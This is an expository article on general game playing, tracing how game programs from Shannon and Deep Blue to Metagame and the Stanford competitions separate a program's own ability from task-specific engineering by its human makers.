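# General Game Playing and the Problem of Telling Generality from Task-Specific Engineering

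## Why winning at a game can say more about the programmer than the program

General game playing is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play, without human help, games whose rules they receive only when play begins. Teams build most famous game programs for a single game, such as chess, and may study that game for years before the match. Since 2005, researchers in general game playing have run competitions to test how programs cope with games that nobody prepared them for. It is still hard to tell a program's ability from the work of its makers. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depending on its harness (the software that sets what a model sees, remembers and can use), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

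### How a classical game program chooses a move

The standard design goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). It uses a game tree, which has a branch for every legal move from the current position, then a branch for every reply, and so on until every line of play has ended. In principle a machine could work backwards from the finished games and play perfectly, but the tree is far too large. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

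The program searches only a few moves ahead and then scores the resulting positions with a formula called the evaluation function. High scores favour White and low scores favour Black. The program assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White, so it picks the move whose worst outcome scores highest for White. This procedure is called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

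The search is mechanical. The knowledge of chess sits mostly in the evaluation function, and people put it there. Shannon offered one as an illustration, which in a more compact notation reads:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. K, q, r, b, n and p refer to kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; w adds up the doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which chess players regard as weak; and m is the number of legal moves. The piece values are common wisdom among chess players. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 are, in Shannon's words, "merely the writer's rough estimate".

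Those estimates can decide a game. Suppose White is a knight ahead, but has two more isolated pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves. The position scores 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, which is good for White. Now double the two estimates. The same position scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and a program playing White will choose a level position over it. The programmer has changed only two numbers, while the rules of chess and the search are the same. Shannon pointed out that a machine of this type does not learn from its mistakes, so its play improves only when someone improves the program.

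### Who beat Kasparov?

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (2001), by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of the machine's builders, describes it in detail and is the best evidence on what went into that result. In searches longer than a minute, the machine itself examined an average of 126 million positions a second, which no person can do.

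An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in February 1996. The team decided that the search was already good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. People created or tuned the large majority of these by hand. Some of the new features addressed specific faults found in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The designers wrote in their slides for the Hot Chips conference that they aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip. Benjamin also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions with help from three other grandmasters. Where the book ran out, a digest of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards the moves that strong players prefer.

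One handmade feature concerned rooks. A rook is usually worth more on a file that no pawn blocks. The team designed the chip to give a rook about half of that bonus when the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn. According to Campbell and colleagues, this feature was critical in the second game of the match, which Deep Blue won.

Hernández-Orallo (2014) argues in *AI Evaluation* that the research team beat Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer. Announcing a competition for general game players in 2005, Michael Genesereth, Nathaniel Love and Barney Pell complained that programmers do most of the interesting analysis for specialized game-playing systems in advance, so that the systems "might as well be teleoperated". Genesereth later asked, in comments to IEEE Spectrum, whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it.

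The teleoperation remark goes a bit too far. A remote-controlled machine plays only as well as its operator, and nobody on the Deep Blue team could have won that match unaided. Shannon had already made the general point that a designer could in principle calculate every move the machine will make, but not in the time available, and that with equal time the machine might well be the stronger player. Some of the human preparation also turned out not to matter. None of the openings prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match, and the endgame databases were not critical.

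A win shows that a program and its makers are together good at a game, but not how much of the credit belongs to each. More detail about the match would not solve this attribution problem. One could remove the rook feature and replay the six games, but the parts of such a machine depend on each other. Search needs an evaluation function to compare positions, and an evaluation function without search badly misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange, when one side is a queen up for only one move. There may be no correct percentage to assign. It is more useful to ask what the program could do if the game changed and its makers could not modify it. Deep Blue, for example, could not have played even a simpler game such as checkers.

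Human champions get help too. Kasparov had books and trainers, and Shannon thought it "hardly 'cheating'" for a machine to store standard openings, since masters also play them from memory. But a person's skill at chess is still better evidence of general ability than a program's, as Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that are good for learning other things. That makes the skill decent evidence of those abilities. A program can reach the same skill without having them. If an engineer studies a test question, works out the answer and writes it down as code, then "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Chollet grants that this is no defect if one wants a chess machine. It becomes a problem when somebody takes the result as a sign of wider ability.

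The problem also remains when programs learn their evaluation functions from data, as many now do. Stockfish, a leading chess program, adopted a neural network for this purpose in August 2020, according to the encyclopaedia article *Evaluation function*. Chollet counts training data as the second of two ways to "buy" skill. He imagines a table that stores a good action for each of an enormous number of situations and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without getting better at anything else.

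### Six ways for human help to get in

People write every program, so we learn little from knowing that one had human help. Minimax is a human invention, and it works in checkers as well as in chess. The rook feature, by contrast, is domain knowledge, meaning facts, strategies or representations that suit a particular game or family of games. Adding it is task-specific engineering, which raises the score on the tested task but does not carry over to others. Help from designers that raises a score without being visible in it is hidden human scaffolding. It has six main channels.

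- Code: the Deep Blue team built its rule about rooks and blocking pawns directly into the chess chip.
- Representation of the task: whoever connects a language model to ARC-AGI-3 can present each screen as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes, and the benchmark leaves that choice open, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out.
- Tuning: in 1988 the makers of Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, adjusted the weights in its evaluation function to fit some 868 grandmaster games, according to the programmer's note *DT eval tune*.
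- Training data: Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the colour code of the earlier ARC puzzles although its prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes as a strong sign that the model had trained on such puzzles.
- Choice of test games: researchers who select the problems on which they test their own method can turn an average result into a best case, a habit that Hernández-Orallo finds in machine learning.
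- Surrounding software: on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% inside one that researchers had built by hand.

The channels overlap. Deep Thought's grandmaster games, for example, were both a means of tuning and a kind of training data. The channels also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A patient judge can read source code but can hardly tell from a neural network what data it was trained on. People noticed the Gemini 3 case only because the model's written reasoning contained the telltale colours.

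### Many games, unseen games and no help

Testing programs on more than one game helps less than one might expect, because a program can contain a separate specialist for each game. Suppose a program has 50 specialist players, each as strong at its own game as Deep Blue was at chess, and a short routine that recognises the game and starts the right specialist. Hernández-Orallo calls this technique the "big switch". The program would appear highly general on a benchmark of those 50 games, but it could not make a sensible move in a fifty-first. Its score would measure how much specialist work went into building the 50 players. Chollet makes the same criticism of benchmarks that collect many known tasks, arguing that adding tasks does not produce a different kind of evaluation.

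The bundle has breadth, the ability to play many games. It lacks novelty, because its designers prepared for every game it plays. The third property is autonomy, which means that nobody helps the program during play or just before it. People often use the word "general" to cover all three, though a system can easily have only one or two of them.

Breadth starts to count as evidence of generality once there are more tasks than anyone could prepare for one by one. Shannon considered a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every chess position, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions. A program that plays well across that many positions must be doing something other than looking up answers. But developers can now prepare for far more tasks in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark,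 solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, repeating this for millions of puzzles. Even a few thousand test games are not many compared with that.

A game can be new to a program but familiar to its programmer, whose knowledge of it may already be in the code. Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer, and calls success in the latter "developer-aware generalization". Only this stricter version deals with the attribution problem.

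The game also has to be new in substance, so chess with renamed pieces wouldn't count. When the ARC Prize Foundation designs games, it tests for this by writing a separate program to solve each of two games, then looking for a single program that solves both. If the single program is at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games are probably too alike. For example, two games with 100-line solutions would fail the test if one 100-line program could solve both.

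A system can handle a broad range of new games without being autonomous. In the nineteenth century, audiences watched a chess "automaton" that had a human master hidden inside. He could no doubt have played a new game if someone had explained it to him, so the apparatus had breadth and could handle novelty, but the machinery itself could not play at all. Deep Blue is a less clear case. It chose its own moves during a game, but people selected its openings beforehand to suit the match situation and could enter last-minute corrections in a small "override" book. This is why the hours just before play matter. If a team receives the rules in the evening and adjusts its program overnight, the team, rather than the program, has adapted to the new game. General game playing requires breadth, novelty and autonomy together. Barney Pell argued in 1992 that the way to get them is to withhold the particular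 games from both the designers and the program until the contest begins.

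## Rules revealed only at the start: Metagame and the Stanford competition, 1992 to 2005

Programs that take the rules of a game as input are older than Pell's proposal. The French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat wrote the first one and published a paper on it in 1968. In the same year Elliot Koffman published work on a program that learned positional games, in which pieces stay where they are placed, as in tic-tac-toe. This early work showed that one program could handle several games. But there was no way to tell which of two such programs was more general, because each researcher chose the games, the rule notation and how much knowledge to build in. Pell proposed a contest that took most of those choices away from the entrants.

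### Pell's argument

Pell (1992) begins *METAGAME* with the reason artificial intelligence researchers took up games. If better thinking wins more games, they can write different theories of intelligence into different programs, let the programs play each other and count the wins. He calls this the competitive performance metric.

The metric also works only if the program, rather than the programmer, does the thinking. Pell takes this to be normally false, because researchers do most of the interesting analysis themselves, even when they build programs that learn. So winning most of its games is no evidence that a program is doing much of interest.

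Pell defends the third premise, a claim about the whole field, with a thought experiment called the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher learns that he will soon receive the rules of a game that a group of people and programs already play at a high level. He will have a fixed amount of time to write a program to play it. He can't talk to the group beforehand, and his pay depends on how many games his program wins or draws against randomly chosen members. Pell asks what experts in computer game playing could tell the researcher that would help, and uses the generality of their advice as a measure of how general their methods are.

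They could give him a list of champion programs. If the game turned out to be chess, he should use the latest version of Deep Thought, but if the game was not on the list, he would have nothing. They could recommend minimax search with very fast routines for updating the board, which works for many games, but he would still need an evaluation function, and the field had little guidance on how to find the right features for one. (Pell makes a partial exception for mobility, the number of moves available to a player, which seemed to matter in a variety of games.) They could recommend a search guided by goals and subgoals, but he would first have to find a human expert. Or they could suggest having a computer build a database of positions. He would then have to do much of the real work himself, working out how to enumerate the positions, how to leave out the impossible and symmetric ones, and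 whether the job was feasible at all.

Pell's argument is weakest where he doubts that machine learning could replace the expert. Most learning programs of the time improved by watching or playing good players, so they needed an expert too. Without one, Pell thought, they would get stuck. His example is the passed pawn in chess, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the far side of the board, where it can become a queen. Getting it there takes many careful moves, which a player will rarely make unless it is already trying to promote the pawn. Two novice programs that learn only from each other would therefore hardly ever see a promotion, and neither would learn why passed pawns are valuable. This may have been true of the programs of 1992, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself.

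The rest of the argument does not depend on the passed pawn example, because the attribution problem remains when programs learn. Pell also points out that chess tournaments discourage the research he wants. A program that analyses games in a general way may well lose to a machine built for one game, so a researcher who wants to win has good reason to specialise.

His remedy, Metagame, keeps the competition but requires the researcher to finish his program before seeing the rules, rather than after as in the Gamer's Dilemma.

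### The parts of Metagame

Before a Metagame tournament, entrants know only the class of games from which it will draw. On the day, a generator produces several new games of that class, the programs receive the rules, and they play many contests of each game against each other. The program with the most wins is the winner. Running such a tournament requires specifying the class, the generator, a protocol for exchanging moves, and time limits.

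Pell wanted the class of games to be so diverse that nobody could analyse every game in it and build the results into a program. He also wanted it to include games that people play, and games of different complexity, so that different methods would suit different games. But he thought that some classes, such as arbitrary theorem-proving games, were too wide and had too little structure to be useful.

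Pell chose the class of symmetric chess-like games, which *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) defines in detail. It contains chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi (Japanese chess), along with a huge number of games that nobody has played. Two players move pieces on a rectangular board, and both can see everything. A player wins by eliminating certain pieces, leaving the opponent without a move or getting certain pieces to certain squares.

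In the definition, a piece's movement has a direction, such as ⟨1, 2⟩ (one square right and two forward), and a set of symmetries that produce more directions from it. The three possible symmetries are left-right mirroring, forward-backward mirroring, and swapping the two numbers. Together they turn ⟨1, 2⟩ into the eight moves of a chess knight. Left-right mirroring alone gives ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨−1, 2⟩, the two moves of a shogi knight. A piece can leap once in its direction, ride through empty squares as a rook does, or hop over other pieces.

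Black's rules are White's rules with the board rotated 180 degrees. On a board with X files and Y ranks, the square (x, y) becomes (X − x + 1, Y − y + 1). If White's goal on an ordinary chessboard is to bring a knight to (3, 8), then Black's goal is to bring one to (6, 1). This keeps the games fair, at least in the sense that both sides have the same rules.

These parts can be combined into pieces that no chess book covers. One of Pell's examples makes any number of knight's leaps across empty squares, must then pass over exactly two enemy pieces in a row, and lands one to three leaps beyond them. The contest depends on chess programmers having no idea what such a piece is worth.

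Entrants can't agree on a notation for each game in advance because the games don't exist until the tournament, so Pell wrote a grammar that can express any move in any game of the class. He also considered having people relay the moves, as was usual at computer tournaments, but expected this to be slow or very boring for them with so many contests to play. He suggested that if the programs communicated directly, the people could play the new games among themselves, and the best human could then play the best program.

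Metagame has three time limits. Pell suggested 24 hours for studying the rules before play, 20 minutes for the play itself and 3 minutes for reflection between games, and admitted that the numbers were arbitrary. The programmer may not help the program during the 24 hours. Pell worried that a clever program might lose to a crude one on a much more powerful machine, but he saw no practical way to compare computing time across different machines. Metagame therefore did not limit how much people could help a program by spending money on hardware.

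### Who should invent the games?

Pell thought new games could come from either people or a program. People can test their games beforehand to make sure they are playable and interesting. But entrants then have to guess what the designers will invent, and an entrant's program may do badly only because its maker misjudged a designer's taste. Pell regarded human designers as an unknown variable in a scientific experiment. He preferred a generator that every researcher could read and run to learn what kind of games to expect.

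Pell wrote a game generator in Prolog. It chooses the board size, the complexity of the pieces, the types of movement and other features by sampling from probability distributions. It generated Turncoat-Chess, the example he analyses in the companion paper.

A generator can produce boring games, and Pell had several answers to this objection. He argued that designing good games by computer is a worthwhile research problem in itself, and that programs do not get bored. If a program ever did judge a game uninteresting, he would take this as a true sign of intelligence.

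A more serious problem with a public generator is that entrants can study it too. A team could run the generator at home for a month, play ten thousand of its games with different program settings, and submit the settings that won most often. The tournament is unlikely to use any of those games, but it will use others from the same distributions, so the team will have prepared for the generator without preparing for any particular game. Pell raised a related concern when he wrote that, because the class of games is still restricted, a naive but fast program might outplay more sophisticated opponents. He left that question for a tournament to settle.

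Tuning a program on the ten thousand practice games does not weaken the claim that it plays symmetric chess-like games well, but it greatly weakens the claim that it plays unfamiliar games well. Nobody can tune a program to games invented in secret, but it is unclear what a good score on them predicts, because the larger population of games they were drawn from is unknown.

Pell's software offered a partial solution. Pell writes in *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* that users can set the generator's parameters for board size, piece complexity, types of goals and number of available moves. Organisers could therefore publish the generator but keep the settings secret until the day of the competition, so that entrants would know the class of games but not which part of it to practise on.

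### Metagamer

Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, presents Metagamer, a program that plays games of this class. It turns a game's rules into an efficient representation of the game and an evaluation function, and uses both with a general search engine. Shannon set the piece values by hand, but Metagamer derives them by applying general principles to each game's rules.

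A much cruder rule than Metagamer's shows how this is possible. The rule values a piece by the number of squares it can reach in one move on an empty chessboard, averaged over all 64 starting squares. A queen gets 22.75, a rook 14, a bishop 8.75 and a knight 5.25. Chess players rank these pieces in roughly the same order, but the rule makes the gaps too wide. Players consider a rook worth less than two knights, while the rule makes it worth more than two and a half. If the knight is restricted to its two shogi moves, the same rule lowers its value to about 1.3, a quarter of what it was, without the programmer needing to know anything about shogi.

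Metagamer did not learn from experience, but according to Pell, its piece values were qualitatively similar to those that experts use in known games, and good enough for it to compete the first time it played a game. It appears to have been the first program to derive useful piece values directly from the rules of different games. When it played chess and checkers against humans and specialised programs, it arrived at some strategies that programmers usually code by hand for a specific game. Its general knowledge was also useful in games that Pell had not known before the competition.

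This is good evidence on the point Pell cared about most. He could not have analysed a game that did not exist yet, so the program must have analysed it. The evidence is weaker on generality in a wider sense. Pell defined the class of games, wrote the generator and chose the general principles that went into the player, and nobody was better placed to know which principles would work. In every game, the player still relied on his domain knowledge about the whole family of games.

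Other people's programs would have been a harder test, but the original Metagame project eventually lapsed, according to *Metagame and General Game Playing*, a web page on machine learning in games. The page also criticises the class of games as ad hoc, with a long, complicated definition full of special cases. These special cases matter for the attribution problem because a developer can expect to meet each one again and can write code for it.

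### Any finite game, in one language

Genesereth and Love, both of Stanford University, and Pell held their 2005 competition at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, with a prize of $10,000. They gave up the chess-like class, so entrants had to be ready for single-player mazes, variants of chess, and games in which a player has partners as well as rivals. They also gave up the generator and had people write the games, the option Pell had liked less in 1992.

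To cover so much ground, the organisers described every game as a state machine. Such a game has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state, and a fixed number of players. For each state, the description determines:

- which actions are legal for each player
- what the next state will be, once every player has chosen an action
- whether the game is over
- what score each player gets, from 0 to 100.

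All players act at the same time on every step. In a game where players take turns, the rules give the waiting player only one legal action, "noop", which does nothing. Players' scores need not add up to a fixed total, so a game can have several winners.

A table can list all the states and actions of a tiny game, but chess has more than 10<sup>30</sup> states, too many to list. The organisers therefore used the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language in which a state is a collection of facts and a small number of rules determine everything else. According to *Game Description*, a lesson in Stanford's course on general game playing, tic-tac-toe takes about one page of GDL and chess about four.

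In the lesson's version of tic-tac-toe, the players are called white and black. Ten facts describe the position at the start. Nine of them have the form cell(1,1,b), which means that the square in row 1 and column 1 is blank, and the tenth is control(white), which means that it is White's turn. The following rule determines who may mark which square:

```
legal(W, mark(X,Y)) :- true(cell(X,Y,b)) & true(control(W))
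```

Capital letters are variables, `:-` means "if", and `&` means "and". A player W may mark the square in row X and column Y if that square is blank and it is W's turn. At the start, nine squares satisfy the first condition and only White satisfies the second, so White has nine legal moves. A separate rule gives Black the action `noop`.

Suppose White marks the corner (1,1). The update rules then produce the facts of the next state, in which cell (1,1) contains an x, the other eight cells are still blank, and control has passed to Black. The program can apply the legality rule to these new facts, and the process repeats until a player has a line or the board is full. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 0, or both get 50 in a draw.

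A program that does only this much can play every game legally, but only at random. The description contains nothing about the centre being a good square, or about blocking an opponent who has two in a row, so the program has to work that out for itself.

### What the scrambled rules hide

The words "cell", "mark" and "control" have no special meaning in GDL. The game's author chose them because they make sense to people. If game authors tend to call the squares of a board cells, an entrant can write code that searches a game's description for the word "cell" and treats whatever it finds as a board.

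To prevent this, as the *Game Description* lesson explains, the people who run matches commonly obfuscate the description, which means replacing meaningful names by meaningless ones. They replace each word by the same nonsense word wherever it occurs. The variables remain, and so do the reserved words that all games share, such as "legal", "true", "does" and "next". In the lesson's example, "cell" turns into "welcoul", "mark" into "dukepse" and the b for a blank square into "lorenchise". *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009) uses Dutch words instead, so that a line of three marks becomes a "brommer" (a moped) and "control" becomes "fiets" (a bicycle). With these replacements, the legality rule looks like this to the program:

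```
legal(W, dukepse(X,Y)) :- true(welcoul(X,Y,lorenchise)) & true(fiets(W))
```

The logic is the same as before, so a program that works only with the logic will find the same nine opening moves. A program that depends on the words will find nothing, because it can no longer recognise a board by the word "cell", give three points to anything called a bishop, or load stored chess openings when the words "king" and "pawn" appear. The "big switch", which recognises a game and starts a specialist for it, also fails if it relies on names. The organisers of a later Minecraft competition used the same idea.

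Scrambling leaves the structure of the rules intact. "Welcoul" still takes three arguments, the position still starts with nine facts that share the same third argument, and the rules still define a "brommer" as three equal entries in a row, column or diagonal. A programmer could store the structure of tic-tac-toe without the names and have the program compare each new description with it. The row and column numbers of a board may also help, since they may survive the scrambling. GDL uses the numerals from 0 to 100 for scores, so they belong to the vocabulary that all games share.

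The organisers considered some recognition legitimate. They thought a player that recognised a game from earlier play and reused what it had learned would probably do better than one that could not, and they hoped to see such players. But an observer can't easily tell whether a program learned a tic-tac-toe pattern from its own earlier matches or its maker stored the pattern in advance, because the program will behave in much the same way in either case.

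### Ninety seconds to study the rules

A server called the Game Manager ran each match. It sent every program the description of the game, its role and two time limits. The start clock was the time for studying the rules before the first move, and the play clock was the time for each move. In the organisers' example of a tic-tac-toe match, these were 90 and 30 seconds.

On each step, the Game Manager sent every program the moves all the players had just made and waited for replies. If a program did not reply in time, the Game Manager picked an arbitrary legal move for it. The Game Manager also sent out the last moves when the game ended, so that programs able to learn could use the complete record.

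Pell's suggested 24 hours of study is 960 times as long as a 90-second start clock. With so short a clock, the organisers hardly had to rely on the teams' honesty, because even a team with secret access to its program could not read unfamiliar rules, think of a strategy, code it and test it in time. But the programs had little time either, which put those that need thousands of practice games to learn a game at a great disadvantage to those that can reason or search straight away.

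The Game Manager withheld the name of the game from the programs and, in the first competition, the identity of their opponents. This ruled out preparation like that of Deep Blue's team, which chose openings to suit the match against Kasparov. Hiding opponents' identities also made it harder for a program to learn about a particular rival, so the organisers said they might stop doing it in later years.

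Humans could not take part in play, and people affiliated with Stanford could not enter programs. The organisers guaranteed that every player would have at least one legal move until the game ended. They also guaranteed that, for every player, some sequence of moves by all the players would lead to the best possible result, so no program would face a game that was hopeless from the start.

### Is it a test of learning?

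A player in the Stanford competition receives a complete description of each game's rules, from which it can build a perfect forward model, a simulator that computes what state would follow from an action. It could win the competition by reasoning and search, without learning anything. One can object that the competition therefore leaves out a large part of what people mean by general ability, since many situations in life come without stated rules.

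Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a test in which the agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and divides it into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Only the evaluation phase counts towards the score. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back.

Schaul and colleagues proposed a separate learning phase to avoid two problems. If the score measured how much an agent improves, an agent could cheat by playing as badly as possible at the beginning. If every game counted equally, an agent would have to be so careful from the start that it might never explore enough to learn. Agents that only reason can skip the learning phase, so the test can put reasoners and learners on the same scale. Schaul and colleagues also wanted to draw the games at random from a suitable description language, with simpler games more likely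 to come up. This would extend the idea of Pell's generator to a much wider class of games.

Pell also wanted programs to learn. He planned to hold many contests of each game, with time for reflection between them, and hoped to judge the programs partly by how much they improved. The Stanford format, with its short time limits and unnamed games, was a step back from Metagame in this respect.

Giving a program the rules at the start is defensible in part, because knowing the rules of a game is a long way from knowing how to play it well. For centuries, people have been working out what follows from the rules of chess. When people learn a new board game, somebody usually tells them the rules first, and we don't think this makes their later skill any less their own.

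Complete rules also make it easier to assign credit. If a program has to discover the rules from what it observes, somebody has to decide how to present the game to it, and that decision can be a form of human help. With GDL, the entrants don't make that decision, and they all receive the same text.

The author of the game still makes a choice of this kind. Consider a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, no number can be picked twice, and the first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because when the nine numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. A program that is good at spotting boards would benefit from the usual description but not from the one with numbers. However, such help goes to every entrant who can use it, and the entrants don't control it. It can make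 general game players look more capable than they are, but it is less likely to explain why one team's program beat another's, unless the winning team guessed better how the organisers would write their games.

The objection is right about what the competition leaves out, but it does not show that the winner's programmer did the work. A good score is evidence that a program can work out how to play from a complete set of rules, not that it could have found the rules by itself.

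The organisers proposed extensions that partly answer the objection. In 2005 they already planned to add games with incomplete information, such as Battleship, where a player can't see the opponent's ships. The original GDL could not express such games conveniently. Thielscher's *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* extended it to cover them, along with games of chance. The extension adds only two keywords, "random" for moves decided by chance and "sees" for what each player observes. It makes the games harder and more lifelike, but it does not meet the objection, because players still receive all the rules and only part of the current position is hidden from them.

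Two further proposals do meet it. One was to withhold the rules and have the players induce them from examples of play. The other, called "really general" game playing, went further in the same direction. Both would test learning more directly, but would again raise the question of who decides what the player sees.

### What each rule shuts out

The rules of the 2005 competition each block a particular kind of human help, and most of them leave a related kind open.

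| Rule | Human help that it shuts out | Related help that can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| The game's rules arrive only when the match starts | Code, tuning or training for that particular game | Code, tuning or training for the kinds of games that entrants expect |
| Nonsense words replace all game-specific words | Knowledge that depends on names such as "cell" or "bishop" | Knowledge that depends on the structure of the rules |
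| Programs get no name for the game and none for the opponents | Stored openings for a named game, preparation against a known rival | Recognition of a game by its rules, or of a rival by its style of play |
| All games come in GDL | A team's own choice of how to present each game to its program | The game author's choice of how to describe the game |
| A short start clock | Changes to the program after the team has seen the rules | Anything the team did before the match |
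| Programs exchange moves with the Game Manager, without people | Advice during play, such as Deep Blue's last-minute corrections to its openings | Larger or faster computers |
| Stanford affiliates can't enter | Inside knowledge of the test games | Guesses based on the games of earlier years |

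## What won the Stanford competition, and which loopholes remained, 2005 to 2016

About 10 to 15 programs entered the Stanford competition each year. The best eight from the preliminary rounds advanced to knockout matches, which typically consisted of three two-player games. *The International General Game Playing Competition*, a 2013 review by Genesereth and Björnsson, lists the winners as Cluneplayer in 2005, Fluxplayer in 2006, CadiaPlayer in 2007, 2008 and 2012, Ary in 2009 and 2010, and TurboTurtle in 2011. TurboTurtle won again in 2013, followed by Sancho in 2014, Galvanise in 2015 and WoodStock in 2016.

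The first two winners derived an evaluation function from the rules of each game. CadiaPlayer instead simulated large numbers of games, and teams then began to compete on how fast their programs could run simulations.

### Evaluation functions made to order

The early programs searched much as chess programs do, but had to build an evaluation function after receiving the rules. Their makers gave them heuristics (rules of thumb) that were not specific to any game. Mobility favours positions in which the program has many legal moves, inverse mobility favours positions in which the opponent has few, and goal proximity favours positions that resemble a won one. Because none of these works in every game, Jim Clune's program, Cluneplayer, spent the start clock playing practice games and used the results to weight the heuristics.

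*Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes a later version of the method. The program scans the rules for things it can count, such as black kings on the board. It then plays random moves to collect sample positions and keeps the quantities that change gradually, because a number that swings with every move is a poor guide to who is winning. It uses the remaining quantities to estimate each side's payoff, which side has more moves available, and how close the game is to its end.

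After two hours with the rules of chess, the program valued a queen at 0.097, a rook at 0.092, a bishop at 0.042, a knight at 0.039 and a pawn at 0.004. Chess players rank the pieces in the same order, but they value a queen at about nine pawns, while the program valued it at about 24. In Othello, the program's formula counted only discs in the corners and along the edges, which avoids the common beginner's mistake of grabbing as many discs as possible. These results are impressive for a program with no prior knowledge of either game, but two hours is far longer than a start clock allows.

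The rules of a game specify only whether a position is won, which is little help in the middle of a game. Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, therefore used fuzzy logic to calculate how nearly a position satisfies the definition of a win (Schiffel and Thielscher, *Fluxplayer*, 2007). For example, if a win requires three facts to be true, a program could score each true fact 0.9 and each false one 0.1, then multiply the scores. A position with one true fact would score 0.009, one with two would score 0.081, and a win would score 0.729, so the search could recognize progress. Plain multiplication fails for long definitions, since even twenty true facts would score only 0.12. Fluxplayer instead combined the scores in a way that kept the score of every true statement above a fixed threshold.

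Schiffel and Thielscher checked their method against more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. Fluxplayer did better than its average in games whose goal was a concrete list of facts or gave partial credit. It did poorly when the facts in the goal were the same in every position within its search depth, because the evaluation function then had no differences to measure.

### How Cluneplayer gave its pieces away

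Cluneplayer reached the final again in 2006 but lost. Genesereth and Björnsson recount that the last game was a variant of checkers with forced moves, and that Cluneplayer had weighted inverse mobility heavily. The game was probably cylinder checkers, which the organisers introduced that year. In it, the left and right edges of the board join up, and a player who can capture must do so.

If Cluneplayer moves a piece to where the opponent can take it, the opponent has to take it. An opponent that would otherwise have eight legal moves then has only one, which is a great success as measured by inverse mobility. Sacrificing pieces was the best way Cluneplayer could find to restrict its opponent, and it usually could not recapture.

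The heuristic assumes, though its maker never wrote this down, that a player with few moves is in trouble. This is usually true in chess, but where captures are compulsory, a player may have only one move because it is about to win a piece. Although inverse mobility contains no facts about any single game, it is still domain knowledge about a large family of games, and this game was outside that family. The practice games should have exposed the problem, but there was time for only a limited number of them.

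The defeat is also good evidence that Cluneplayer was autonomous, because anyone who had played checkers would have wanted to stop it after the second lost piece, and the rules did not allow that.

Clune's 2007 formula for cylinder checkers does not reward the sacrifice. It estimates mobility from the numbers of pieces and kings, not from the moves currently available, so losing a piece lowers both the expected payoff and the estimated mobility. The approach was strong despite the lost final. Clune (2011) reports in his dissertation that his programs finished first or second three years in a row.

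### Choosing moves by playing at random

CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson of Reykjavik University, won in 2007 using Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently become popular in computer Go (Finnsson and Björnsson, *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing*). The method estimates how good a move is by playing many simulated games from it to the end and averaging the results. It repeats four steps until time runs out.

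The first step, selection, decides which move to try next. Łańcucki (2013), in *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery*, gives the usual formula:

score = average result + k √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of simulations so far, n is the number that began with this move, and k is a constant that the programmer chooses. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has neglected. Take a position with three moves after ten simulations, with k = 1 and a win counting as 1:

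| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

The program selects C, even though C has the worst average, because it has tried C only twice. In the second step, expansion, it adds a position that follows C to the tree it keeps in memory. In the third, simulation, it plays from there to the end of the game, choosing every player's moves at random or nearly so. Suppose the program loses. In the fourth step, backpropagation, it updates the record of every move on the path. C now has one win in three and a score of 1.23, while B has risen to 1.56, so the next simulation starts with B. After thousands of rounds, most simulations go to the strongest moves, and the program plays the one with the best record.

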